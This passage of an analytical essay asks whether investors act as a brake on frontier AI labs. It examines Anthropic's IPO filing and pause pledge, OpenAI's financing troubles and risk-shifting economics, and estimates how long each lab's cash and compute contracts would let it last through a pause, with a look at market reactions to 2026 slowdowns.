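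AI developers with rich parent companies make it harder for other developers to pause. Anthropic says it competes for computing with companies that have far more money and often their own data centres, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If Anthropic gave up capacity during a pause, one of them could take it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also resell Claude through their cloud businesses, which handled 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They offer their own models and could promote those instead if Claude fell behind.

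### Would Anthropic wait alone?

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic won't wait, but finds one exception in Amodei's plan for slowing down. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do. The rest of the plan depends on the whole industry joining in.

The filing's wording partly supports him. Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on having the most advanced models. It also warns, as Yeni Şafak reports, that precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals "that do not adopt similar constraints". In the September draft, it called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier".

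None of these sentences rules out Anthropic pausing alone. In warning about competitors, the company even assumes that it will sometimes accept limits they don't, as it did with the month's delay to training. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. That duty would allow the directors to stop, but it doesn't oblige them to. Mowshowitz's conclusion is an inference about what Anthropic intends, and he also thinks the company wants to sound like a normal business and so plays down how much it would give up for safety.

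It matters which models the company would delay. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace. At the launch, it said the call concerned models that could fully automate AI research, not current ones, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also says it needs AI that improves AI to keep up with its rivals. It would therefore be asking shareholders to accept a delay to the technology it has told them the business depends on.

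Amodei made his listing-day promise about three weeks after the public filing, and he attached neither a condition about what rivals do nor a test. The pledge that Anthropic dropped in February tied a pause to stated levels of capability, which gave outsiders something to check. Under the new promise, Anthropic decides for itself how much confidence is enough.

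## The view that investors are themselves a brake on AI development

Both of the views above assume that investors want labs to move fast, whereas a third view holds that doubtful investors help slow them down. On this view, capital is limited, and an investor who doubts that AI will earn back its cost has a reason to put in less money. A lab that can't pay for its next data centre will slow down whatever its leaders want.

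The lab hasn't chosen this, so it isn't restraint in the sense used here. It could still slow the race more than a pause by a single lab would, since doubt about AI tends to affect every company that raises money for it. In a comment, a reader of Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, writes that AI improves because computing power and the number of researchers keep multiplying, which requires investment to keep multiplying too. The reader therefore expects a crash to slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet.

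### Who doubts the returns

Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, looked at the 493 companies in the S&P 500 index that remain after excluding seven big technology companies. Their profit margins and revenue per worker were flat, so he concluded that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" outside the technology industry, according to The Indian Express' *‘Zero financial payoff outside tech’*. He also thinks ordinary companies don't need the latest model and won't pay for it. Anthropic's sales are some evidence against this, since most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old, but many of the buyers may be technology companies.

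NDTV Profit's *Is AI Worth The Cost?* collects other doubters:

- Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimates that AI can profitably automate only about 5% of all tasks and will add 0.9% to US output over ten years.
- Jim Covello, who heads global equity research at Goldman Sachs, argues that AI must solve complex and valuable problems to justify its cost. Earlier breakthroughs such as the internet offered a cheap replacement for something expensive.
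- Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the industry, calculates that the hyperscalers (the companies that build the largest data centres) need at least $3 trillion of AI revenue to break even.

The gap between spending and income is large. Microsoft and Amazon together report AI revenue of $60 billion to $70 billion a year, against about $400 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*. Spread over five years of use, though, that spending comes to about $80 billion a year, excluding electricity and the cost of earlier construction.

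Revenue has also grown faster than most doubters expected. Acemoglu first published his estimate in 2024, before Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $81 billion ten months later. Investors still became nervous, and in the month to 23 October 2026 an index of chip makers' shares fell 14% and shares in the cloud company CoreWeave fell more than 38%.

These critics are mostly arguing about profit, and someone can agree with all of them without believing that investors will slow the labs down. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, does connect the two. He told CNBC, as quoted by Futurism, that OpenAI had realised the market "doesn't necessarily appreciate the reckless approach to growth and spending" and was trying to look more responsible.

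### Campaigns aimed at funders

Some campaigners try to increase investors' doubts. SOC Investment Group, which presses companies on behalf of shareholders, wrote to Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley in October 2026 to ask them to postpone Anthropic's listing, and later urged pension funds to be careful about buying the shares. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* lists heavy spending, weak profits and poor governance among the group's concerns. The group has also filed shareholder proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle asking them to disclose what their AI products earn.

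Other campaigners appeal to investors' consciences. On 18 November the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic reckless. The statement's signatories included the Nobel laureate economist Oliver Hart, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The physicist Max Tegmark, who also signed, asked would-be investors to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

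Anthropic listed the next day and raised $81.3 billion. A campaign like this has to discourage many buyers at once, because another fund can buy whatever one fund refuses. Ordinary worries about profit probably lowered the price more than the campaign did. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion when it listed, rather than the $2 trillion first expected, and Exame (2026) attributes some of the weakness to concern about AI spending.

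Campaigners also disagree about whether a crash would help them. Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, expects it to leave executives short of money and too distracted to fight off restrictions. Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, expects the core investment in frontier AI to survive and worries more about the effect on policy. If a bubble seemed to have burst, politicians might stop listening to AI experts, many of whom earned their reputations by predicting fast progress. Both could be right, because after a crash politicians might find it easier to regulate unpopular companies but be less willing to prepare for AI systems more powerful than today's.

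### How OpenAI changed its plans

OpenAI is the best test of this view because it depends heavily on outside money. In 2025 it signed computing deals worth about $1.4 trillion over eight years, while its annualised revenue was heading for $20 billion. It had little debt itself. Its partners borrowed instead, and a senior OpenAI executive described the strategy as using "other people's balance sheets", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025).

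OpenAI first wanted to build its own data centres, and its staff spent much of 2025 looking for sites. It found that it would have to pay a significant premium to borrow alone, but that lenders offered better terms if a safer tenant such as Oracle signed the lease. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, which relies on a report by The Information, describes the compromise that followed at one site in Texas. SB Energy, which is backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, would build and operate the campus, and OpenAI would control the design of everything inside.

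In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told other leaders the company might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough. OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets. Some directors were reconsidering its infrastructure deals, according to Techzine's *OpenAI is underperforming relative to its own expectations*, while Sam Altman, the chief executive, argued that a shortage of computing was holding back growth. He and Friar called the report "ridiculous" and said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can", in a statement quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*. Bond investors responded to the report by selling debt linked to data centres, according to Bisnow.

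By then OpenAI was planning to spend up to $600 billion on computing by 2030, according to Fortune (2026). The earlier figure of $1.4 trillion covered more years, so the two are not directly comparable. Nvidia had cut its planned investment in OpenAI from up to $100 billion to between $20 billion and $30 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *Nvidia’s $100 Billion OpenAI Bet Shrinks and Signals a New Phase*.

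OpenAI expanded its plans again in July, raising its expected spending through 2030 to $750 billion and announcing the first data centre for which it would be the lead developer, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026). If doubts about returns were restraining the company in April, they were having little effect by July.

Investors did change the terms of a deal in Ohio. Nvidia considered guaranteeing about $250 billion for a campus that OpenAI would rent for up to 20 years. When this was reported in July, Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% during the day. In August it signed a guarantee of at most $105 billion, which covers some of the rent, power bills and value of the buildings if OpenAI defaults. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, links the reduction to worries about circular financing. The campus could still reach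 8 gigawatts. The smaller guarantee moved risk from Nvidia to others without obviously reducing how much computing OpenAI will get.

### Borrowing without a credit rating

A credit rating is an agency's published judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay. Borrowers rated in the upper range, known as investment grade, usually pay less interest and can borrow from more funds. OpenAI is still unrated but plans to borrow, partly because its autumn funding round has gone slowly.

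The higher interest may not matter much. Suppose OpenAI borrowed $20 billion at 9%, rather than the roughly 6% US companies now pay on average. It would owe an extra $600 million a year, just over 1% of the cash it expects to burn in 2026. A lender that refuses to lend, or offers much less, is a bigger obstacle. SoftBank reportedly had to shrink a loan backed by its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because lenders struggled to value them, according to The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle*.

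OpenAI's weakness also hurts its partners. The rating agency S&P cut Oracle to the lowest investment-grade rating, one notch above junk, and called OpenAI a "key credit risk". OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's $638 billion of contractual obligations. If Oracle's lenders become more cautious, OpenAI could find it harder to get new data centres, even if it borrows nothing itself.

But bigger companies have kept borrowing as interest rates rise. US companies sold about 30% more bonds in 2026 than in the same period of 2025, although average yields had risen 1.2 percentage points. For a decade, higher yields had usually meant fewer bond sales. Vossos, in *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise*, attributes the change to technology companies that expect enormous profits from AI and will pay what lenders ask. Most other companies still borrow less when rates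 rise.

So investors' doubt slows a company like OpenAI before it slows Google, and it may not slow a foreign government at all. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) warns that China could benefit in the long term if the AI bubble burst.

The slowdown might not last either. Telecom companies laid far too much fibre in the 1990s and many went bankrupt, but their cables now carry internet traffic. Labs that survived an AI crash could likewise rent the leftover data centres cheaply, although chips lose value much faster than cables.

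### Why a company short of money may gamble

The main objection to relying on investors is that financial trouble can make a company more reckless. Michael Jensen and William Meckling described one reason, which economists call risk-shifting, in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Shareholders keep what is left after lenders have been paid, but if the company fails, they can lose no more than their shares. Once a company owes a lot, its shareholders can gain from a gamble that mostly risks the lenders' money.

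Suppose a company owes lenders 100 and must choose between two plans. The safe plan will certainly be worth 90. The risky plan has a 40% chance of being worth 160 and will otherwise be worth nothing.

| Plan | Average total value | Lenders get on average | Shareholders get on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Risky | 64 | 40 | 24 |

Under the safe plan, the lenders take all 90. The risky plan has a 40% chance of success, which would pay the lenders their 100 and leave 60 for shareholders, so the shareholders' expected payoff is 24. They therefore prefer the risky plan even though it destroys 26 of value, because the expected loss of 50 falls on the lenders.

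If the same company had no debt, its shareholders would get 90 from the safe plan and 64 from the risky one, so they would choose the safe plan. Once the debt passes about 43, they prefer the risky plan. At a debt of 50, they get 40 from the safe plan and 44 from the risky one, so they prefer the risky plan even though the company is solvent and the safe plan would repay the lenders in full.

The example doesn't fit labs well because they have raised most of their money by selling shares, so their shareholders would bear most of the loss from a bad gamble. This is especially true of Anthropic, whose shares are worth far more than it has borrowed.

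It could fit a lab better after the lab's value has fallen sharply. Compute commitments that a lab can't cancel work much like debt. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have taken on large obligations that accountants don't necessarily count as debt. If OpenAI's shares lost most of their value while it still owed years of rent, its shareholders would have little left to lose. Oracle, the developers' lenders and Nvidia, through its guarantee, would then bear much of the cost of a failed bet.

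Lenders know about this problem and try to prevent it. They can claim particular assets if a borrower defaults, lend for short periods, or write limits on the company's behaviour into the contract. But these measures protect the lenders' money, and a lender has no special reason to object to a model that endangers the public if it is likely to sell well.

A lab without debt can also gamble. Its leaders may lose their jobs or control of the company if it falls behind, so they may gamble on a small chance of catching up rather than accept a safe decline. The effect on safety could be similar to that of risk-shifting between shareholders and lenders, even though no lenders are involved.

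### Slower spending and safer conduct

If a lab has less money for chips, it may train its next large model later, which gives researchers more time to study existing models and governments more time to write rules. This is the best safety argument for welcoming investors' doubts, and it holds even if investors don't care about safety.

How a lab spends its remaining money also matters. When OpenAI became more careful about costs in early 2026, it scaled back projects outside its core business but kept expanding Codex, its programming tool, according to Techzine. That fits a company trying to earn more and spend less. Techzine doesn't say whether OpenAI cut safety work, but research that produces no product would be an obvious place to save money.

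A shortage of money also puts testing at risk, because it makes a lab less able to delay releasing a finished model. Training fewer models doesn't help much if the lab releases each one before understanding what it can do.

Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry's effects on society, says in CBS News' *Big Tech is all in on AI* that companies are making a "deliberate push for AI everywhere", even where customers don't want it, because they have to justify what they have spent. Investors who demand returns can therefore slow data centre construction while speeding up product releases.

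## How long OpenAI and Anthropic could last through a pause

The longer a company can last through a pause on the cash it has, the less influence investors have over it. OpenAI and Anthropic each held over $100 billion at the end of September 2026. But OpenAI expects to spend more than twice what it earns in 2026, while Anthropic's income roughly covers its spending.

A pause could affect sales in different ways:

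- The lab stops training new models, and sales keep growing as planned.
- It holds back a finished model, and sales stop growing.
- It stops selling its models as well.

This section first assumes that each lab raises no new money and that its costs stay as planned, since labs order most of their computing in advance. OpenAI's figures are less reliable than Anthropic's, because most of them come from unnamed sources rather than SEC filings.

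### OpenAI

OpenAI expects $105 billion in revenue and $40 billion in cash burn in 2027, according to a report by The Information that CNA (2026) summarises. It must therefore plan to spend about $145 billion that year.

OpenAI had over $100 billion in liquid funds at the end of September, according to The Information, as cash.ch (2026) reports. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion "on its balance sheet", according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The larger figure may include assets that OpenAI can't spend quickly, so $100 billion is the safer estimate. It is also a fair guess for the start of 2027, because the roughly $15 billion that OpenAI has raised in its latest funding round, according to Tom's Hardware, should about cover what it burns in the last quarter of 2026.

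| Sales in 2027 | Revenue | Cash burn | $100 billion lasts | $130 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow as forecast | $105 billion | $40 billion | 30 months | 39 months |
| Stay at the November run rate | $50 billion | $95 billion | 13 months | 16 months |
| Stop | $0 | $145 billion | 8 months | 11 months |

The top row looks optimistic even without a pause. OpenAI is still releasing models, but its run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that customers had been slow to spend more, largely because OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, had a weak debut. If revenue still reached $70 billion in 2027 and then stayed there, OpenAI would burn $75 billion a year, and $100 billion would last 16 months.

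Those rows assume that sales never recover, which is too harsh for a short pause. If OpenAI's run rate climbed in a straight line from $50 billion in December 2026 to $160 billion a year later, it would produce the $105 billion in revenue that OpenAI forecasts for 2027. If a pause delayed that climb by six months, revenue would be about $64 billion, or $41 billion less. OpenAI would burn $81 billion that year and enter 2028 with less than $20 billion, which would last under six months at the burn it expects for 2027. It would have to raise money again almost as soon as the pause ended, and probably well before.

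Stopping training could save some of this money. In February 2026 OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on computing through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). If computing takes half of the $145 billion and training takes two thirds of that, training will cost about $48 billion in 2027. With sales stalled at $50 billion, $100 billion would last about 25 months if OpenAI saved the full cost of training, and a little over 14 months if it saved a quarter. OpenAI would save none of this money if it only held back a model it had already trained.

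OpenAI's forecasts of its cash burn have also been unreliable. In early 2025 it predicted that it would burn about $8 billion in 2026. It later raised that to $17 billion, then $25 billion, and now $45 billion. Its forecast for 2027 rose from $20 billion to $57 billion, then fell to $40 billion. If the 2027 burn ended up 80% above the current forecast, just as the latest 2026 forecast is 80% above February's $25 billion, $100 billion would last less than 17 months even without a pause.

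### Anthropic

Anthropic has about $249 billion. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, and its share sales in November raised another $117.6 billion before fees, more than the first reports suggested. It had raised about $105 billion on the day trading began, but banks that run a listing can usually buy extra shares at the offer price, and Anthropic's banks bought 147 million. That brought the offering to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed. The company received $91.6 billion of the proceeds, and existing shareholders who sold shares received the rest. A private sale to seven technology companies added $26 billion, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026).

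Anthropic could borrow more. Banks have given it a $15 billion credit line, and it has the option to sell another $77 billion of convertible notes to Amazon, Broadcom and Google, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). But a pause might break the conditions on some of this money, so it is safer to leave it out when estimating how long the company could last.

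By 10 November, Anthropic's compute commitments had grown slightly to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to 30 September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). These bills become operating costs when they fall due, and Anthropic's present operating costs already include about $40 billion a year for computing. Adding the $70.7 billion to those present costs would therefore count much of the computing twice.

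A better estimate replaces the present computing bill with the one that is coming. Anthropic's cash barely changed in the third quarter, so it must have paid out about as much as the $17 billion it took in. Computing cost about $10 billion of that, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). That leaves $7 billion for everything else, or $28 billion a year. Adding the $70.7 billion gives about $99 billion for the year to September 2027. (This assumes that the quarter's cash balance got no help from new borrowing, and that staff and other costs stop growing.)

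Anthropic's costs would rise after the first year. It expects about $447.5 billion of its commitments to fall due before the end of 2030, according to CNN Chile. Subtracting the first year's payments leaves roughly $378 billion for the following 39 months, or $116 billion a year. With the same $28 billion a year for everything else, Anthropic would need $144 billion a year.

| Anthropic's revenue | Burn in the year to September 2027 | Yearly burn from then to 2030 | How long $249 billion lasts |
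|---|---|---|---|
| Grows to $99 billion, then $144 billion a year | None | None | No limit |
| Stays at October's run rate of $81 billion | $18 billion | $63 billion | Past the end of 2030 |
| Falls to half of that | $58 billion | $104 billion | Almost three years |
| Stops | $99 billion | $144 billion | About two years |

Anthropic could survive for about two years without selling anything. It would save a little more by no longer paying the cloud companies that resell Claude. Reseller fees and marketing took about 19 cents of every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

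The assumption of flat sales is too optimistic for a long pause, since Anthropic would be unlikely to keep all of its customers for three years without a new model. But a six-month or one-year pause looks affordable in every row. Even if sales stopped completely for a year, Anthropic would have about $150 billion left, more than OpenAI has now.

A pause in training could also save Anthropic some of the $5 billion a quarter it spends on short-term computing rentals. The company could let those rentals lapse and serve the same customers with machines it had been using for training.

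### Which contracts Anthropic could leave

The length of Anthropic's runway depends heavily on these contracts. Tom's Hardware went through the prospectus and listed how much each supplier is owed and when Anthropic can walk away. The main ones are:

| Supplier | Amount | Term | How Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases | Only if one side defaults |
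| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | If Microsoft seriously breaks the contract, or for machines it fails to deliver |
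| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | If Nscale misses its targets or seriously breaks the contract |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Mostly if Lambda can't secure its building in time |

Except with SpaceX, Anthropic can end its computing contracts only when something goes wrong, usually on the supplier's side. Deciding that a model is too dangerous to train doesn't count. In September, when its planned buildout came to $518 billion, Anthropic said that for about 80% of that amount, it either couldn't cancel or would have to pay whether or not it used the machines, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* (2026).

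Anthropic's ten-year contract with Amazon works like a minimum spend, averaging $11 billion a year. If Anthropic uses less than it promised, it has to pay the difference. A pause would waste money immediately if Amazon checks the total every year, but if Amazon checks only at the end of the ten years, Anthropic could use little during a pause and catch up later.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is much easier to leave. When SpaceX first described the deal in its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026), Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month and either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. The deal has since grown, and Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the machines, which SpaceX expects to do in December 2026. Anthropic can't give notice until the initial periods end in January and March 2027, so it could be out of the whole contract by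 about the end of June 2027. Leaving would save about $37 billion a year, more than a third of what Anthropic would burn each year from late 2027 if its sales had halved.

It isn't clear whether the $900.9 billion includes the part of the SpaceX deal that Anthropic can cancel. If it doesn't, Anthropic's costs would be up to $37 billion a year higher than in the table above until it gave the machines back, and cancelling would only bring its costs back down to the table's figures.

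If Anthropic cancelled during a pause, it would also hand the machines back to a rival that hadn't paused. SpaceX can end the deal too, so Anthropic could lose the capacity just when it wants to restart.

Anthropic might be able to rent out idle machines if its contracts allow it. Nvidia chips would be the easiest to rent out because so many companies write software for them. The chips it leases through Broadcom are TPUs, which Google designed for a narrower group of users. Andrew Giudici of the rating agency KBRA therefore considers them harder to lease again, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). In a joint pause, every lab would be trying to offload training machines at once, so rents would probably fall.

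Some bills would shrink only if suppliers delivered late. Nscale, for example, charges for machines as it delivers them and Anthropic accepts them. Anthropic has arranged a further $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, and what it pays depends partly on how much becomes available. A pause in 2027 would be over before most of those machines arrived.

### What a default would trigger

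Anthropic could face harsher terms from Broadcom before it missed a payment. Under a March 2026 deal, it can pay some of its rent by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which normally carry 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and the holder can exchange the notes for shares at 85% of their market price.

On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost an extra $1.7 billion a year. The discount would let the holder swap the notes for shares worth about $49 billion, a gain of more than $7 billion at the expense of other shareholders. Anthropic could afford both, but a pause that slowed its sales could trigger them even if the company still had plenty of cash.

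An actual default would be far more serious. Anthropic warns that some failures to make payments or meet other contract terms could make a large part of its lease obligations due immediately, according to Business Standard's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. The same failures could limit its use of the $42 billion facility, leaving it with less money available just as those obligations came due. It has already put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

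If Anthropic's sales fell by half, it would have about $88 billion left after two years. If it then defaulted on a lease and half of the $161.2 billion in Broadcom rent became due at once, it would owe about $81 billion, leaving only about $7 billion for staff and other suppliers. Soon after the November offering, it could have paid the same bill and kept more than $160 billion.

The losses would spread to the companies that financed the machines. In October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion to a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the amount outstanding, Broadcom must pay the difference. For example, if $60 billion were outstanding and the chips sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay $13.5 billion and the lenders would lose the remaining $16.5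 billion.

This arrangement protects Broadcom's most senior lenders fairly well, so they have less reason to worry about a pause. Broadcom has more reason to worry, because it could have to pay up to about $43 billion on this one deal and it expects Anthropic to become its largest computing customer in 2027.

### Where the danger lies

The danger for Anthropic is mostly in the future. Tony Trzcinka, a bond investor at Impax Asset Management, describes the company in The Business Times as having "very strong liquidity and extraordinary future obligations". Its computing costs fell from 251% of revenue in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, because sales grew faster than new computing hardware arrived. They rose to 58% in the third quarter. If revenue stayed at October's run rate, the payments due in the year to September 2027 would take up 87% of revenue.

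To cover its costs after that, Anthropic needs revenue about 78% above October's run rate, which isn't much for a company whose sales rose 47% in a single quarter. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) calculates that growth at that pace would bring in about $200 billion over the next four quarters, but forecasts slower growth. A six-month interruption would therefore reduce Anthropic's margin for error but not necessarily endanger the company. A pause that permanently lost it customers would be more dangerous, because the machines would keep arriving.

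Anthropic could reduce the risk by signing fewer contracts while it still has the cash. In the six months after the end of 2025, its minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion, and its leases that hadn't yet started rose from about $50 billion to $321 billion. Each new contract makes a future pause more expensive, and Anthropic's leaders chose to sign them while arguing that the industry should slow down.

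OpenAI could run out of cash in about a year if its sales stay flat, and it has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times. If it paid $75 billion in 2027, it would owe an average of $225 billion a year from 2028 to 2030, four and a half times its November run rate. Some of the $750 billion may be easier to cancel than that figure suggests, since OpenAI described a similar total in July as expected spending. But OpenAI has to keep growing very quickly to use the computing it has planned for.

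### The terms that would settle the question

Publishing the revenue conditions in Broadcom's notes would make it much easier to estimate how long Anthropic could last through a pause. Even a short pause could trigger the higher interest rate if the conditions require sales to rise every quarter, but they would hardly matter if Anthropic could meet them with half its present sales. The definition of a failure to perform also matters, because a lab that paid every bill might still fail to perform by refusing to accept new machines.

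Anthropic could also publish a payment schedule that separates what it must pay from what it can cancel, and say whether it is allowed to rent its machines to others. Newspapers have reported totals of $518 billion, $807 billion and $895 billion for its commitments, but these mix minimum and maximum payments and cover different periods, so they don't show how much it must pay.

OpenAI has published much less than Anthropic. If it goes public in 2027, it will have to issue a prospectus with audited cash flows, and investors can then compare its contracts with Anthropic's. The most useful number would be how much of its training bill it could avoid by pausing, because that could determine whether its cash lasts for one year or two.

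## What investors did when companies slowed down in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026, which provides a little evidence of how investors react when a lab slows down. Anthropic's shares rose on the day its chief executive explained a delay to its next model, while OpenAI struggled to raise money in the months after it paused training. In both cases investors received other news at the same time, so the effect of slowing down is hard to judge.

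Anthropic had no public share price until 19 November, and OpenAI still has none. The closest substitute for an OpenAI share price is that of SoftBank, which trades in Tokyo and owns about 13% of OpenAI, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). The table includes one event that had nothing to do with safety, the June reports about OpenAI's listing, because it helps explain what happened in September.

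| Date in 2026 | What the company did | What investors did |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model | Bought $65 billion of new shares in May, at a $965 billion valuation |
| 26 June | OpenAI reportedly considered listing later because markets were unsettled | SoftBank fell by as much as 13% during the day |
| 18 August | OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some training | Not measured |
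| 31 August | Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training environments | Not measured |
| 14 September | OpenAI put off its listing to 2027 | SoftBank had its sharpest fall in about three months |
| Late September | OpenAI paused training again and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Discussed putting in at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion |
| 6 November | OpenAI collected the first part of a smaller round | Paid $11 billion at $1.25 trillion |
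| 19 November | Anthropic listed at $83 a share and promised to pace its work | Shares closed at $97.17, up 17% |
| 30 November | Anthropic explained a delay of at least six weeks to its next model | Shares closed at $106.45, up 15.9% |
| Early December | OpenAI was still trying to complete a $20 billion round | Had not yet committed the full amount |

### How an event study works

Economists usually measure reactions like these with an event study. They first estimate what a share would have done that day without the news, which they call its expected return. To do this they take several months of earlier trading and work out how the share normally moves with the market. The abnormal return is whatever remains:

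abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here b measures how strongly the share price responds to the market, and a is the share price's average daily drift. Suppose b is 1.5 and a is zero. If the market falls 2% on the day a lab announces a pause, the expected return is −3%. If the lab's shares actually fall 5%, the abnormal return is the difference, −2%. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that would be a loss of $30 billion.

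Researchers must also choose a window, the days over which they add up abnormal returns. A one-day window can miss price moves if the news leaked early or investors took time to understand it. A longer window includes those moves but also includes reactions to unrelated news.

Shares also move for no obvious reason. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by 3 percentage points on an ordinary day, researchers can learn very little from a 2% fall, and would need to see a fall of about 6% before attributing it to the announcement. Over ten days the ordinary variation grows to about 9.5 points, so the fall would need to be about 19%. Researchers usually solve this by averaging many events. With 25 unrelated pauses, the one-day variation in the average would be only 0.6 points, and an effect of little more than 1% would stand out. But there were only a handful of pauses in 2026, and those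 in August and September were at companies without a share price.

The method also needs the news to surprise investors and to arrive by itself. Neither was true of the events in the table.

### Why OpenAI's postponed listing hurt SoftBank

On 14 September SoftBank's shares had their sharpest fall in about three months after Sam Altman put off OpenAI's listing, according to *OpenAI sagt IPO überraschend ab, Softbank taumelt in Tokio* (2026). Two days later the cost of insuring SoftBank's debt for five years reached about 384.6 basis points, its highest level since 2023, according to Bloomberg figures in 新浪网's *OpenAI IPO年内无望，软银变现窗口或再延后，五年期CDS飙至三年新高* (2026). At that price, insuring $10 million of debt cost roughly $385,000 a year.

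On 29 September, Altman explained the decision in terms of safety. He said OpenAI had to be able to make "confident safety claims" about its models before going public, and that he didn't want to "barrel, all guns blazing, towards an IPO" (Raj, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public*, 2026). In a Bloomberg television interview the same day, he said he wanted OpenAI to make its current decisions without the outside pressure that a listed company faces (凤凰网, *踩刹车，但OpenAI要再融2000亿*, 2026). But he also thought it would be "kind of bad for the world" if OpenAI waited too long.

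SoftBank's shares had already fallen by as much as 13% on 26 June, when the reported reason for a possible delay to OpenAI's listing was that volatile technology shares might put buyers off. A listing would give SoftBank's stake in OpenAI a visible market price and might reduce the discount at which SoftBank's own shares trade, according to Prokerala's *SoftBank stock plunges 13 pc on reports of possible OpenAI IPO delay* (2026). SoftBank's shareholders lose that benefit for a while whether OpenAI delays for safety or because the market is weak, so a fall in SoftBank's shares does not necessarily show that investors are punishing a company for being careful.

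The September news wasn't much of a surprise either, because OpenAI's finance chief had already spoken of a 2027 listing and the June reports had pointed to the same year. On Saturday 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for a slower pace across the industry, so investors in Tokyo had both pieces of news to react to on Monday.

SoftBank's share price is a poor proxy for OpenAI's value. If the OpenAI stake made up half of SoftBank's value, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value would lower SoftBank's by only 5%, and on many days news about its other holdings would hide the change. Those holdings include the chip companies Arm and Intel, and SoftBank has borrowed against both stakes. SoftBank's shares fell 14.5% on 20 November, more than in June, during a general decline in Asian technology shares and without any new pause at OpenAI.

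Putting off a listing also isn't restraint in itself, because it doesn't delay any model. It might make restraint easier if Altman is right about the pressure on listed companies. But it means OpenAI needs more money from private investors, who were proving difficult by November.

### OpenAI's pauses and its autumn funding round

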